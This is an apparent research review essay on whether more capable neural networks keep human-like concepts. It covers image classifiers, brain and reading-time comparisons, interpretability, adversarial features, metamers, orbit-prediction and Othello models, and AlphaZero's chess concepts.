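
### Classifiers that passed their most human-like point

*Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues, 2022) compares networks' judgements of similarity with people's. People saw a small patch of a photograph and two distorted versions of it, such as a blurred one and a noisy one, and chose the version that looked closer to the original. A network makes the same choice by comparing its representations of the patches, and its score is the average percentage of raters who agree with it. Guessing scores 50, and people score 73.9.

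Across 722 networks, the score first rose with accuracy and then fell. The best scores came from networks that classified only 20–40% of photographs correctly. A network with 52% accuracy scored 68.5, and one with 66% accuracy scored 67.2. These differences are small, but an untrained network scores 64.3, so training adds a few points at most.

This is the shape Olah drew, but the peak comes at too low a level of capability, because the most human-like networks were still poor classifiers. Judging which patch is more distorted also has little to do with concepts such as "tree". Kumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the fall, including that better classifiers learn to ignore distortions, but none accounted for it.

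*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compares which parts of a photograph people and networks use to recognise an object. The human data came mainly from an online game where players revealed the parts they thought would help a partner recognise the object. Players tended to choose animals' faces and the working parts of tools. For each of 84 networks, Fel and colleagues mapped how strongly each pixel affected the network's answer, then correlated this map with a map of the players' choices. They divided the result by 0.66, the typical correlation between two halves of the players, so a score of 100% means that a network matches people as well as people match each other.

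The network that best matched people, DenseNet121, had a match of only 38%. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, the match fell as accuracy rose. The most accurate network, ConvNeXt, classified 85.8% of photographs correctly but had a match of 22%, the same as a network with 63% accuracy. Half of the 84 networks matched people no better than a single map that averaged all the players' choices and mostly marked the middle of the picture.

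Brain recordings show a similar decline. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023), Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues used 135 networks to predict the activity of neurons in two monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. The more accurate networks tended to predict this activity less well. Each monkey saw only 14 images, though in many positions.

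In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) extended the comparison to several hundred networks and included the accuracy of five people on ImageNet with corrected labels. The accuracy of 111 networks was within the human range, and that of four was above it. As accuracy increased, networks first became better at predicting neural responses, then worse. EVA-02 (2023), one of the four that surpassed people, predicted neural responses about as well as a much weaker network from 2019.

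The last three studies are not fully independent, because they come from the same laboratory at Brown University, which also collected the human maps. The peaks also occur at different levels of accuracy. Similarity to people in judging distortions peaked at 20–40% accuracy, though on very small images, and similarity to monkey neurons peaked at about 70% in one large set of recordings. In another test by Fel and colleagues, people and networks had to detect animals when only some of the important parts of a picture were visible. The most human-like network in that test had an accuracy of 63%. If similarity fell because networks had surpassed people, we would expect these peaks to be closer together and nearer human ability.

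Fel and colleagues also suggest that networks may be gaining accuracy through shortcuts. Some of ImageNet's labels are wrong, and its photographs contain clues such as watermarks and typical backgrounds. A network that learns these clues will score higher without having better concepts. Olah expected networks to become less human-like because their concepts would become better and stranger, but shortcuts would make networks less human-like because some of their concepts had become worse.

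### Studies that found no fall

Newer networks usually have different designs, more data and more elaborate training, any of which might make them less like people. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) therefore trained over 600 networks under controlled conditions. They measured how well each network predicted activity in four visual areas of monkeys' brains, and how closely its pattern of confusions between objects matched that of primates.

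Neither kind of likeness fell. If C is the computing power used in training, in units of ten trillion operations, the trends were roughly

likeness in behaviour = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

likeness to the brain = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

The first formula approaches a perfect score of 1, while the second levels off at 0.48. But under the first, halving the remaining gap takes 2^(1/0.06), or about 100,000, times as much computing power, so perfect agreement is far beyond anything Gokce and Schrimpf tested. They warn that the trends may not continue at larger scales. Some of the networks also matched the brain fairly well before any training, so predicting neurons is a poor test of whether a network has learned human-like concepts.

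Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, compared mistakes on individual images. They had 90 people and 52 networks sort altered pictures, such as sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs, into 16 categories. Two accurate classifiers will agree on most pictures even if they work quite differently, so the study corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

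error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here, two classifiers agree if they are both right or both wrong. Suppose a person and a network are each right on 95% of pictures. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on 90.25% of pictures and both wrong on 0.25%, so the expected agreement would be 90.5%. If they actually agree on 95%, their error consistency is (95 − 90.5)/(100 − 90.5), or about 0.47.

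*Beyond accuracy* (2020), an earlier study by Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann, found that networks made much the same mistakes as each other, but their error consistency with people was barely above zero. In the 2021 study, the results varied across 17 sets of pictures. On five sets, people were more accurate than the networks, and the better networks made more human-like mistakes. On the other twelve, networks had overtaken people in accuracy, and the better networks' mistakes were no more human-like than those of the rest.

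This is some of the best support for Olah's curve, since likeness to people rises while networks are below human level and stops rising once they are above it. But the five sets, which include sketches, silhouettes and outlines, mostly test recognition by shape, while most of the twelve involve changes such as noise, low contrast, false colours and rotation. The kind of picture could explain the difference just as well as ability. People also saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, so the networks had overtaken them only at recognising things at a glance.

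### Do weak networks make children's mistakes?

Hobson proposed comparing image networks with young children. If strange concepts are merely bad ones, as Shah thought, weak networks and young children should make similar mistakes.

In a related 2023 study, Lukas Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann compared 146 children aged 4 to 15 with neural networks. Even the four- to six-year-olds recognised distorted pictures better than networks trained on ImageNet did. The children also relied mainly on shape, as adults do, while the networks relied more on texture. For example, if a picture fills a cat's outline with elephant skin, someone who relies on shape will call it a cat, while a network that relies on texture will call it an elephant.

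So these networks weren't just immature versions of human vision, which fits Hobson's suspicion that concepts can be bad in more than one way. But the children were more accurate than the networks, so this isn't quite the test he proposed. A stricter test would compare the mistakes of children and networks with the same accuracy. Even four-year-olds may be too old, since they already know most everyday kinds of object. Toddlers, who sometimes call every four-legged animal a dog, might be a better match for a network that is still learning such categories.

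Networks' reliance on texture is also not fixed. Geirhos and colleagues found that several of the networks trained on much larger sets of pictures relied more on shape, though none did so as much as people. Shah expected better networks to have more familiar concepts, and this result supports that view in this respect, at least for the networks of 2021.

### Language models as readers

People slow down when they read a word they didn't expect, so their reading times show what they expect. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, p, and the word's surprisal is log₂(1/p) bits. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. If a model's probabilities match people's expectations, its surprisals should predict how long people spend reading each word.

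In 2023, Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler reported that larger models in the GPT-Neo and OPT families predicted text better but reading times worse, as they had found earlier with GPT-2. Names were one of the main sources of error. A reader who has never heard of a small town might find its name as surprising as a word with a probability of about 1/1,000, or 10 bits, while a large model that has seen the name many times might give it a probability of 1/4, or 2 bits. The reading time predicted from the model's probability would then be much too short.

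In another paper that year, Oh and Schuler examined models at different stages of training. Most predicted reading times best after about two billion tokens, then predicted them less well even as they got better at predicting text. This rise and fall resembles the one Olah drew, but the fall seems to come from the models knowing more text than any reader, not from their having concepts that people couldn't understand. Someone who had memorised the same text would presumably have reading times closer to the large model's predictions.

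The evidence from brain scans is less clear. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* reviews 25 studies that used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, while people read, listened or watched. In most of them, researchers predicted the activity at each point in the brain from a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers. Several studies found that larger models gave better predictions, and in one, accuracy rose with the logarithm of model size. The review takes this as support for the view that models and brains are converging.

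But part of the improvement may come from the method. Larger models usually have more internal numbers, which give researchers more weights to adjust when fitting the models to brain data. When Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same width and design, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a developing child, matched the brain about as well as models trained on billions, although the extra training improved text prediction.

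### Is there a valley of confused abstractions?

The dip in Olah's curve, where middling networks are harder to interpret than very simple ones, is often called the "valley of confused abstractions". The online post *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?* quotes an exchange in which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda doubted that the valley exists for language models. He said that tiny image networks are very hard to interpret, but single-layer language models are easier to interpret than large ones.

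The post's writer replied that this could still fit the curve. One-layer models might be on the high part of the curve before the valley, and the large models of the time might still be in the valley. But nobody had said in advance where the valley should begin or end, so almost any observation could fit. The writer also noted that GPT-3 was already superhuman in some respects, which makes it hard to place on the curve.

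Olah explained in the comments that he had drawn the curve for a talk in about 2017 and that people shouldn't take it too seriously. He had noticed that among networks that read handwritten digits, one with no middle layers is easy to understand, but one with a single middle layer is very hard. He had also noticed that image networks get gradually easier to understand as they get larger, up to AlexNet and InceptionV1. He said these observations were not rigorous or systematic.

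Olah also listed other possible causes. Networks might memorise small, easy data sets, which would give them features tied to particular examples. ImageNet is harder to memorise, so networks trained on it might have clearer features because of the data and not because they are stronger. Larger networks might also have more room and therefore store fewer features in superposition. Or the pattern might occur only in vision. He suspected a mixture of causes, but thought superposition was the main one in language models.

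If superposition causes the valley, a network in the valley might have familiar concepts that are just hard to find, and a better tool for separating features would make the network easier to interpret. If the original explanation is right, the concepts themselves would be confused, and no tool would help much.

Another commenter asked whether the curve should show the amount of a model's ability that people can understand, instead of the fraction. Suppose a tiny model can do 10 things and we understand 9 of them, while a large one can do 1,000 and we understand 300. The share we understand falls from 90% to 30%, but the number rises from 9 to 300. Nanda and Olah could then both be right. For an overseer, though, the 700 things that nobody understands probably matter more.

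Roland Zimmermann and colleagues tested the rising part of the curve more systematically in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). They showed people pictures that strongly activated one unit of a network and pictures that didn't, then asked which of two new pictures would activate it more. People who can predict this have some idea of what the unit detects. Across nine networks, neither larger networks nor larger data sets made the units easier to understand. None was easier to interpret than InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), the network that had impressed Olah, and some newer ones seemed harder. This counts against a continued rise after InceptionV1. But the test covers single units, so it would miss familiar concepts that a network spreads over many units.

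### Ability, data or training goal?

More accurate networks are not necessarily more human-like. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared networks' odd-one-out choices with those Hebart and colleagues had collected from people. A network's ImageNet accuracy had almost no relationship with how often it made the same choice as people (a correlation of 0.099).

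Agreement with people depended much more on a network's training goal than on its design. Changing the goal while keeping the design the same changed agreement substantially. Networks with the same goal agreed with people to a similar degree across different designs, even though their accuracy varied a lot. Networks trained on captioned pictures or on larger and more varied collections agreed with people better. Agreement also varied by subject, with networks representing food and animals well but royal and sports-related objects poorly.

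Geirhos and colleagues found a similar contrast between two powerful networks. Noisy Student learned from 300 million pictures, and CLIP learned from 400 million pictures with captions. Noisy Student was more accurate than people overall on the altered pictures, but its mistakes weren't very human-like, while CLIP's were among the most human-like in the study. No single factor explained the difference. A standard network trained with labels from CLIP was no more robust, and CLIP's training goal worked badly with an older design.

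Geirhos and colleagues also checked whether networks share mistakes because they learn the same shortcuts from the same data. If so, two networks with the same architecture trained on very different pictures should have less in common than two networks with different architectures trained on the same pictures. They found evidence for this, which suggests that some of the agreement between networks comes from their data, and that networks trained on what children see might make quite different mistakes.

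Data and goals can't be the whole explanation, though, because a network can become less human-like while both stay the same. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, a 200-layer network was most human-like after its first few passes through ImageNet, then became less so as its accuracy improved. The language models that fitted readers best after two billion tokens also fitted them less well as training continued. Linsley and colleagues found in 2025 that, among the more accurate networks, neither size, design nor type of training data explained which ones best predicted neurons.

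The most plausible explanation is that a network's likeness to people depends on both its training goal and how far it has been optimized for that goal. Early in training, a network improves most by learning obvious regularities that people also use. Later, it can improve only by using whatever else separates the categories or predicts the next word, which may be of no use to people. On this view, likeness would peak when the useful regularities that people also notice begin to run out, whether or not the network has reached human ability by then. This could happen early for blurred patches and much later for shapes.

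### Training networks on human judgements

Training a network to be more human-like can also make it more accurate, which is evidence against the idea that people's concepts fit capable networks poorly. Fel and colleagues trained networks both to label photographs correctly and to make their maps of important pixels resemble the players' map. One network's match with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy improved by about 4%. In their 2023 study, Linsley and colleagues found that networks trained this way predicted the responses of monkey neurons better than any others they tested. The networks had standard designs, so design can't have been the main obstacle to making them more human-like.

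Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, used similarity judgements instead. They first adjusted one large network until it imitated people's choices of the odd one out. They then used it to produce many artificial judgements about ImageNet photographs, and trained other networks to copy those judgements.

Agreement with people improved most on choices between broadly different things. The extra training raised it from 36–57% to 66–69% on these choices, where guessing would give 33%. One network had placed lizards near plants and fruit because of their similar textures, colours or backgrounds, and the training moved the lizards closer to other animals. For choices within a single category, agreement rose less, from 46–63% to 59–63%. This fits Ngo's guess that AI systems are less likely to share our high-level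 abstractions unless developers do something about it.

Two much more capable systems, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with people only about as often as the better ordinary image networks did, or slightly more. They agreed with people less than the networks with the extra training, which were far less capable overall. Both Gemini models are now old, but the comparison shows that general ability alone had done little to bring these judgements closer to people's.

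In 32 of 40 tests, the extra training also made the networks more accurate at learning a new category from a single example. They coped better with unfamiliar kinds of pictures too. In the toy model's terms, this is some evidence that people are near a ridge, since moving towards them led to higher ground. But ordinary training hadn't brought the networks there, even when they classified photographs as well as people do.

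## Can a system predict well without the concepts people use?

Some of the networks in these comparisons classify photographs as accurately as people do but rely on different parts of the picture. Human concepts therefore aren't necessary for accurate prediction, at least on some tests. It is less clear how much a system can predict without them, or whether what it uses instead would work on other tasks.

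### Simulating every particle

Wentworth described the extreme case in the discussion of Rohin Shah's newsletter. Shah had asked whether an AI system with extreme capabilities should at least know what people mean. Wentworth answered that it need not, because it could reason about molecules, fields or individual neurons without treating some chunks of matter as people who mean things, and in principle "no predictive power whatsoever would be lost".

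A predictor that tracked every particle in a forest could work out where each would be tomorrow without having the concept "tree". But anyone who wanted to learn from its predictions whether a particular tree would fall would have to specify which arrangements of particles count as a fallen tree.

No real system could work this way. A one-tonne tree contains about 10²⁹ atoms, and a computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second would need over 3,000 years to do one operation for each atom. It would also have to measure every atom first, and, as with the gas, small errors would soon make the measurements useless. Any real system therefore needs abstractions that summarise the atoms, but this doesn't determine which ones. A system with far more memory than people might track every branch and rarely need the concept of a tree.

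Shah expected the systems people build to be capable of using the human level of description, even if they also use others.

### Correlations without categories

Hobson thought there was some chance of AI systems that use nothing recognisable as a concept. Such a system might learn that 90% of blue objects are egg-shaped and 95% of cubes are red, along with many similar facts, without ever sorting the objects into kinds.

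Suppose there are two kinds of object, which differ in how often they have each of 20 yes-or-no properties. Within each kind, the properties are independent. A system that recognises the two kinds needs only 41 numbers: the share of objects that belong to the first kind, and how common each property is in each kind. A system that records how common each property is and how often each pair occurs together needs 210. Even those 210 numbers aren't always enough to predict from several properties at once, and a full table of every combination would have over a million entries. A system with limited memory is therefore better off using categories, provided the objects do fall into kinds.

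But a system can benefit from the kinds without deciding which one an object belongs to. The best way to tell the kinds apart is to give each property a weight and add up the evidence, and the system could base all its predictions on the resulting score. An overseer would then find a sliding scale instead of a yes-or-no concept. This wouldn't be very alien, since people also treat some birds as more typical than others.

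### Learning from labels that look wrong

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) showed that image networks can learn from patterns that people don't notice. An adversarial example is an input altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. Ilyas and colleagues argue that these alterations work because networks rely on patterns that help them classify images but are easily disrupted by small changes.

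"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" measures a feature's usefulness by labeling one category +1 and the other −1, multiplying each picture's label by the feature's value, and averaging over all the pictures. A feature is robust if this average stays above zero after the most damaging small change to each picture. Suppose ear shape and a faint texture both score 0.6 for telling dogs from cats. If small changes can lower the score for ear shape by only 0.1 but the score for texture by 1, ear shape still scores 0.5, while texture falls to −0.4 and points to the wrong animal on average. Ordinary training rewards only the original 0.6, so it doesn't favor ear shape over texture.

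Ilyas and colleagues tested whether fragile patterns are enough to learn from. For each picture in a training set, they chose another category, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. They altered the picture slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat", so the labels looked wrong to people. They then trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

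| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a random new label for each picture | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the same new label for all pictures in a category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so guessing would score 10%. If every dog in training had the label "cat", a network that relied on visible shapes would call real dogs cats and score close to zero. The network in the last row scored 43.7%, so it must have relied heavily on the fragile patterns.

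Networks with different designs could use these patterns too. Ilyas and colleagues trained five designs on the altered pictures. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also most easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network. Networks can thus converge on features that people don't use. But the test photographs came from the same collections and categories as the training pictures, so the experiment doesn't show whether the patterns would help with a new task.

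It also doesn't show that people couldn't learn the patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people looked at adversarial images and guessed which label a computer had given each one. They did better than chance on most of the images, though some may have been less subtle than those of Ilyas and colleagues.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that involve a useful pattern from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular network. A picture that fools a network is therefore not enough to show that the network has an alien concept.

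### Inputs that only a network treats as the same

A screen can mix red and green light to make a yellow that looks identical to pure yellow light. Colour scientists call such pairs metamers. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) generated the equivalent for neural networks. They recorded a network's activity at one layer in response to a natural image or sound, then adjusted an artificial input until it produced matching activity. If the network ignored only what people ignore, people should recognise the artificial input as the same kind of thing as the original.

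*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises a study of more than a dozen designs of image network, in which people sorted artificial images into 16 categories. People could recognise some of the images made to match the networks' early layers. Images made to match deep layers looked like noise, and people sorted them little better than the chance rate of about 6%. Their performance collapsed in the same way for two networks that recognise spoken words.

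These networks must discard information that people rely on. Ordinary tests don't reveal this because they use natural photographs, which don't look like noise. A network can therefore classify every test photograph correctly and still have a much broader category of "dog" than people do.

Other networks don't seem to share these broad categories. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) reports that networks also struggle to classify the deep-layer metamers of other standard networks. Many networks can learn the fragile patterns, however. A grouping that other networks don't share is more likely to be an accident of one network's training than a regularity that any capable learner would find, so we have little reason to expect it to help with new tasks.

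*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this view. Its method switches between several networks while adjusting an image, so the result has to match all of them. Some of these images were recognisable even when they matched deep layers. The features the networks shared were apparently closer to human vision than those any single network used.

### Orbits without gravity

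Planetary motion is a useful test case because we know the law behind the data. Johannes Kepler could predict orbits very accurately by treating them as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, which also applies to many other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

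They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is the maximum. They then trained it further to predict the strength of the gravitational force on a planet. According to Newton,

force ∝ (mass of planet × mass of sun) / distance²

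so doubling the distance reduces the force to a quarter. This extra training used 9,000 simulated systems and two force values from each test system. A program then searched for a short formula that matched the network's predictions.

The search gave a different wrong formula for each of five samples. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses, so the force didn't depend on distance. The search itself wasn't at fault, because it found Newton's law all five times when Vafa and colleagues applied it to predictions from a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

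The network may not use any of the five formulas, because a search returns the best-fitting formula it finds even if the predictions follow no simple rule. A planet's mass also has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the network could have learned little about mass from the positions. But this can't fully explain the failure, because Vafa and colleagues got another wrong formula when they trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses.

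The network's solution didn't transfer to predicting forces, but it may still have resembled a human one. The simulated planets didn't pull on one another, so ellipses were enough to predict their positions. The network may have learned something like Kepler's description of orbits without learning Newton's concept of gravitational force. In a 2023 study, Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravity from a network trained on orbits, but they had built his laws of motion into its design.

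Vafa and colleagues also gave a smaller test to the language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions from each of five solar systems, with force values for ten of them, and had to predict the rest. The models weren't told that the values were forces. Most of their predictions were poor, even though they had presumably read about Newton's law many times. The test was small and all three models are now old, but the result shows that a system can have learned about a concept without applying it where it would help.

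### Enough of the board

The same researchers trained networks on lists of moves in Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board. Each network's top predicted move was legal over 99% of the time. But when the researchers trained one network further to reproduce the board, it often got some discs wrong but still got the set of legal moves right. It had apparently kept only as much information about the board as it needed to find legal moves.

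This abstraction is coarser than the one people use, but it did transfer. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to answer three new questions about the board, with and without earlier training on moves. These are the results for the transformer:

| Question | Accuracy without earlier training | Accuracy with earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does black have more discs in the top or bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
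| Does black have more discs along the edge? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

So a network doesn't need an accurate human-like picture of the board to do well on new tasks. But these tasks are much more closely related to the original game than forces are to positions.

### Two ways to draw a skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that produce almost exactly the same output. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel draws a picture of a skull.

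The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing parents for the next generation from 15 pictures at a time. For comparison, Kumar and colleagues started a network with the same structure from random weights and used standard training to make it copy the finished skull.

The networks were organised very differently inside. The Picbreeder network represented the left and right sides together from an early stage and had separate neurons for features such as the mouth and eyes. Changing one of its weights could open the mouth or make the skull wink. The copy's internal patterns had no symmetry until the final layer, and changing any of its weights distorted the picture meaninglessly. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's representation fractured, because it splits up information that belongs together, and entangled, because changing one part of the picture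 also changes unrelated parts.

They argue that a network like the copy would have more difficulty learning new things, such as how to draw a different face. But their main evidence comes from changing weights, which tests learning only indirectly. A network that draws one picture also doesn't need a general concept of a face.

The Picbreeder network isn't evidence that learners find human-like concepts on their own either, because people chose the parents in every generation. Symmetrical shapes appeared among the skull's ancestors long before the skull did, perhaps because people like symmetry. When other researchers used Picbreeder's evolutionary method to reproduce target pictures without human choices, the networks were larger and more complicated than the originals, so human guidance may have mattered more than the method.

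### Are strange concepts just a result of narrow tests?

If Shah was right that strange concepts succeed only because tests such as ImageNet are narrow, those concepts should fail on new tasks and disappear as training becomes broader.

The orbit study fits the first prediction. The network had a huge amount of data, but all of it was for one task, and its solution failed on another. The Othello result fits less well, because the coarse version of the board was useful for new questions. Fu and colleagues' physics networks support the second prediction, since their rules became shorter when those rules had to cover more systems.

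It is harder to tell whether broader training has the same effect on language models. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the total wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right. It may have developed a single procedure for adding up any kind of object, or enough separate procedures to cover them all. We can't tell which from its correct answers, just as we can't tell from the finished skull how a network drew it. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network to draw two skulls, then four, eight and eventually trillions, to see whether it begins to represent symmetry. They think it could, or that it could just produce more fractured representations with fewer errors.

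The effect of broader training on a strange concept should depend on why the concept works. If a network recognises wolves by the snow behind them, photographs of wolves in summer would make the snow less useful, and the network would have to learn something better. But if it recognises them by a subtle fur pattern that all wolves have and people have never noticed, more varied photographs would make it rely on the pattern more. Shah's reply therefore applies only to strange concepts that become less useful as the training data becomes more varied.

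The experiment with altered pictures can't show which of these the fragile patterns resemble. Researchers could learn more by training networks on altered pictures from one collection and testing them on photographs of the same things from another, taken with different cameras in different places. Patterns that still worked would be less likely to be quirks of the first collection.

Developers can also discourage fragile patterns directly through adversarial training, which teaches a network to give the right answer even for altered pictures. Of the methods that Feather and colleagues tried, this did the most to make metamers recognisable, though it didn't fully close the gap with people. But *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* reports that removing fragile patterns from the training data also made networks less accurate on natural images. By contrast, the networks that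 researchers trained on human judgements became more accurate. Both results make sense if human concepts are better than many of the shortcuts that networks learn but don't capture everything useful in a picture. In that case, training only for accuracy will favour some patterns that people don't use. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that networks will be both robust and interpretable only if developers explicitly build human assumptions into their training.

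## What concepts do systems that outperform people in games and science use?

The best image classifiers label photographs only slightly more accurately than people do, but programs that play board games have progressed from random moves to playing far better than any human. Their developers saved copies during training, so we can check whether the programs used human concepts when they played about as well as people, and what concepts they used once they played better.

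### Corner sequences in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. Over centuries, players worked out joseki, standard sequences of corner moves that give both sides a fair result. In 2017, the AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and random moves and learned by playing against itself. Its training included no human games, so it had to find any joseki through self-play.

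*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) gives a timeline of the corner moves AlphaGo Zero played during its three-day training run. After 10 hours, it favoured a weak move. By 47 hours, it most often played the 3-3 invasion, a sequence also common in professional games, in which a player takes a corner by placing a stone on the third line from each edge. Before the run ended, AlphaGo Zero had switched to a variation that was new to people.

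After about 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. It was therefore still using a common human sequence for some time after it had surpassed people, and replaced it later. Olah's curve predicts roughly this order.

Human beginners soon learn about ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only late in training, when it was already strong in other ways. DeepMind also trained a similar network to imitate expert players. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within a day. Discover quotes the researchers' conclusion that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy "qualitatively different to human play".

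Shared moves are only indirect evidence of shared concepts, because a corner has a limited number of good moves and two players can choose the same one for different reasons. Researchers have to look inside the network to learn more about its concepts.

### When chess concepts appeared in AlphaZero

DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, learned chess in the same way. Its network takes a position, gives each move a probability and estimates who will win. A search program then uses both outputs to look ahead. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues studied the network without the search, using copies saved during a million steps of training.

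McGrath and colleagues looked for human concepts with linear probes. Each layer of the network turns a position into 16,384 numbers. A probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to predict a score for a concept such as king safety. They chose the weights using about 100,000 positions from human games, then tested the probe on 30,000 others. They added a penalty that kept most of the weights at zero, to prevent the probe from constructing a concept that the network didn't already represent.

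For concepts with a graded score, they measured success by

r² = 1 − (probe's squared error) / (squared error from always guessing the average)

If guessing the average gives a squared error of 4 and the probe gives 1, r² is 0.75. A perfect probe scores 1.

Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, an older chess program whose evaluation includes separate scores for factors such as threats and king safety. McGrath and colleagues added 116 more specific concepts, such as whether a piece attacks two others at once. Many concepts became much easier to detect from around 32,000 training steps. By 64,000 steps, a probe could predict Stockfish's overall evaluation with an r² above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards. A second training run gave very similar results.

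The concepts also became useful for predicting AlphaZero's evaluations in a familiar order. Material, the total value of each side's pieces, came first, at about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) followed from about 32,000. By 128,000 steps, the piece values that best predicted AlphaZero's evaluations were close to those beginners learn, with a rook worth more than a bishop.

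Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, reached similar conclusions by studying random samples of 100 games between earlier and later versions, before he saw the other results. He thought the 32,000-step version beat the 16,000-step version mainly because it evaluated material better. He found that the 64,000-step version assessed king safety better, and that the 128,000-step version was better at predicting which attacks would succeed.

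AlphaZero had no human games to copy, so finding these concepts in it is good evidence that people's basic chess concepts come at least partly from the game itself. But the probes could find only concepts that somebody had already defined, so the results could have been the same even if half of what AlphaZero had learned had no human name.

### What a probe can't show

A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't have the concept being probed for. Suppose a king without pawns in front of it nearly always has an open line leading to it in the test positions. A probe for missing pawns would then succeed on a network that represents only open lines.

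The network may also contain information that it never uses. Anyone can count the pieces from the network's input, so a successful probe for the number of pieces shows nothing about what the network has learned. McGrath and colleagues therefore ran the same probes on the input for comparison. They also tried to predict random scores, to check that the probes weren't succeeding just because they had so many numbers to work with.

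Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapt from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding three conditions for saying that a pattern inside a network represents a property. First, the pattern must carry information about the property, which is the only condition a probe tests. Second, the network must use that information, so that removing it makes the network worse at its task. Third, the pattern must be able to misrepresent, so that copying it from one input into another makes the network treat the second input as if it had the property.

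Testing the other two is hard in chess because concepts depend on one another. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen shielding its king from attack. Moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check, which changes two concepts at once. We could alter the network's internal numbers instead, but the result might not correspond to any possible position, and we would then learn little from the network's next move.

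A failed probe is hard to interpret too. Some concepts, especially ones about pawns, were never easy to detect. Others, including threats, were easiest to detect in early layers and much harder in later ones. The network may have used them for an intermediate calculation and then discarded them, or kept them in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar decline in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. They may be right that the deeper layers drift towards alien representations, but McGrath and colleagues' two explanations would also account for the decline, and neither requires concepts that people couldn't understand.

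### Two histories of the opening

McGrath and colleagues also compared AlphaZero's training with five centuries of recorded games. White has 20 possible first moves. The variety of first moves in a set of games can be measured in bits, where n bits is equivalent to 2ⁿ equally popular moves.

| Source of first moves | Bits | Equivalent number of equally popular moves |
|---|---|---|
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
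| Top-level human games, end of 20th century | 1.87 | 3.7 |
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after a million steps, three runs | 2.76–3.02 | 7–8 |

At first, people opened almost only with the king's pawn, and they gradually tried more openings. AlphaZero began by trying every opening move and then narrowed its choices, settling on most of the standard openings between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps. (The last row slightly overstates the variety, because training deliberately included some random moves.) Even so, people and AlphaZero ended up playing many of the same moves.

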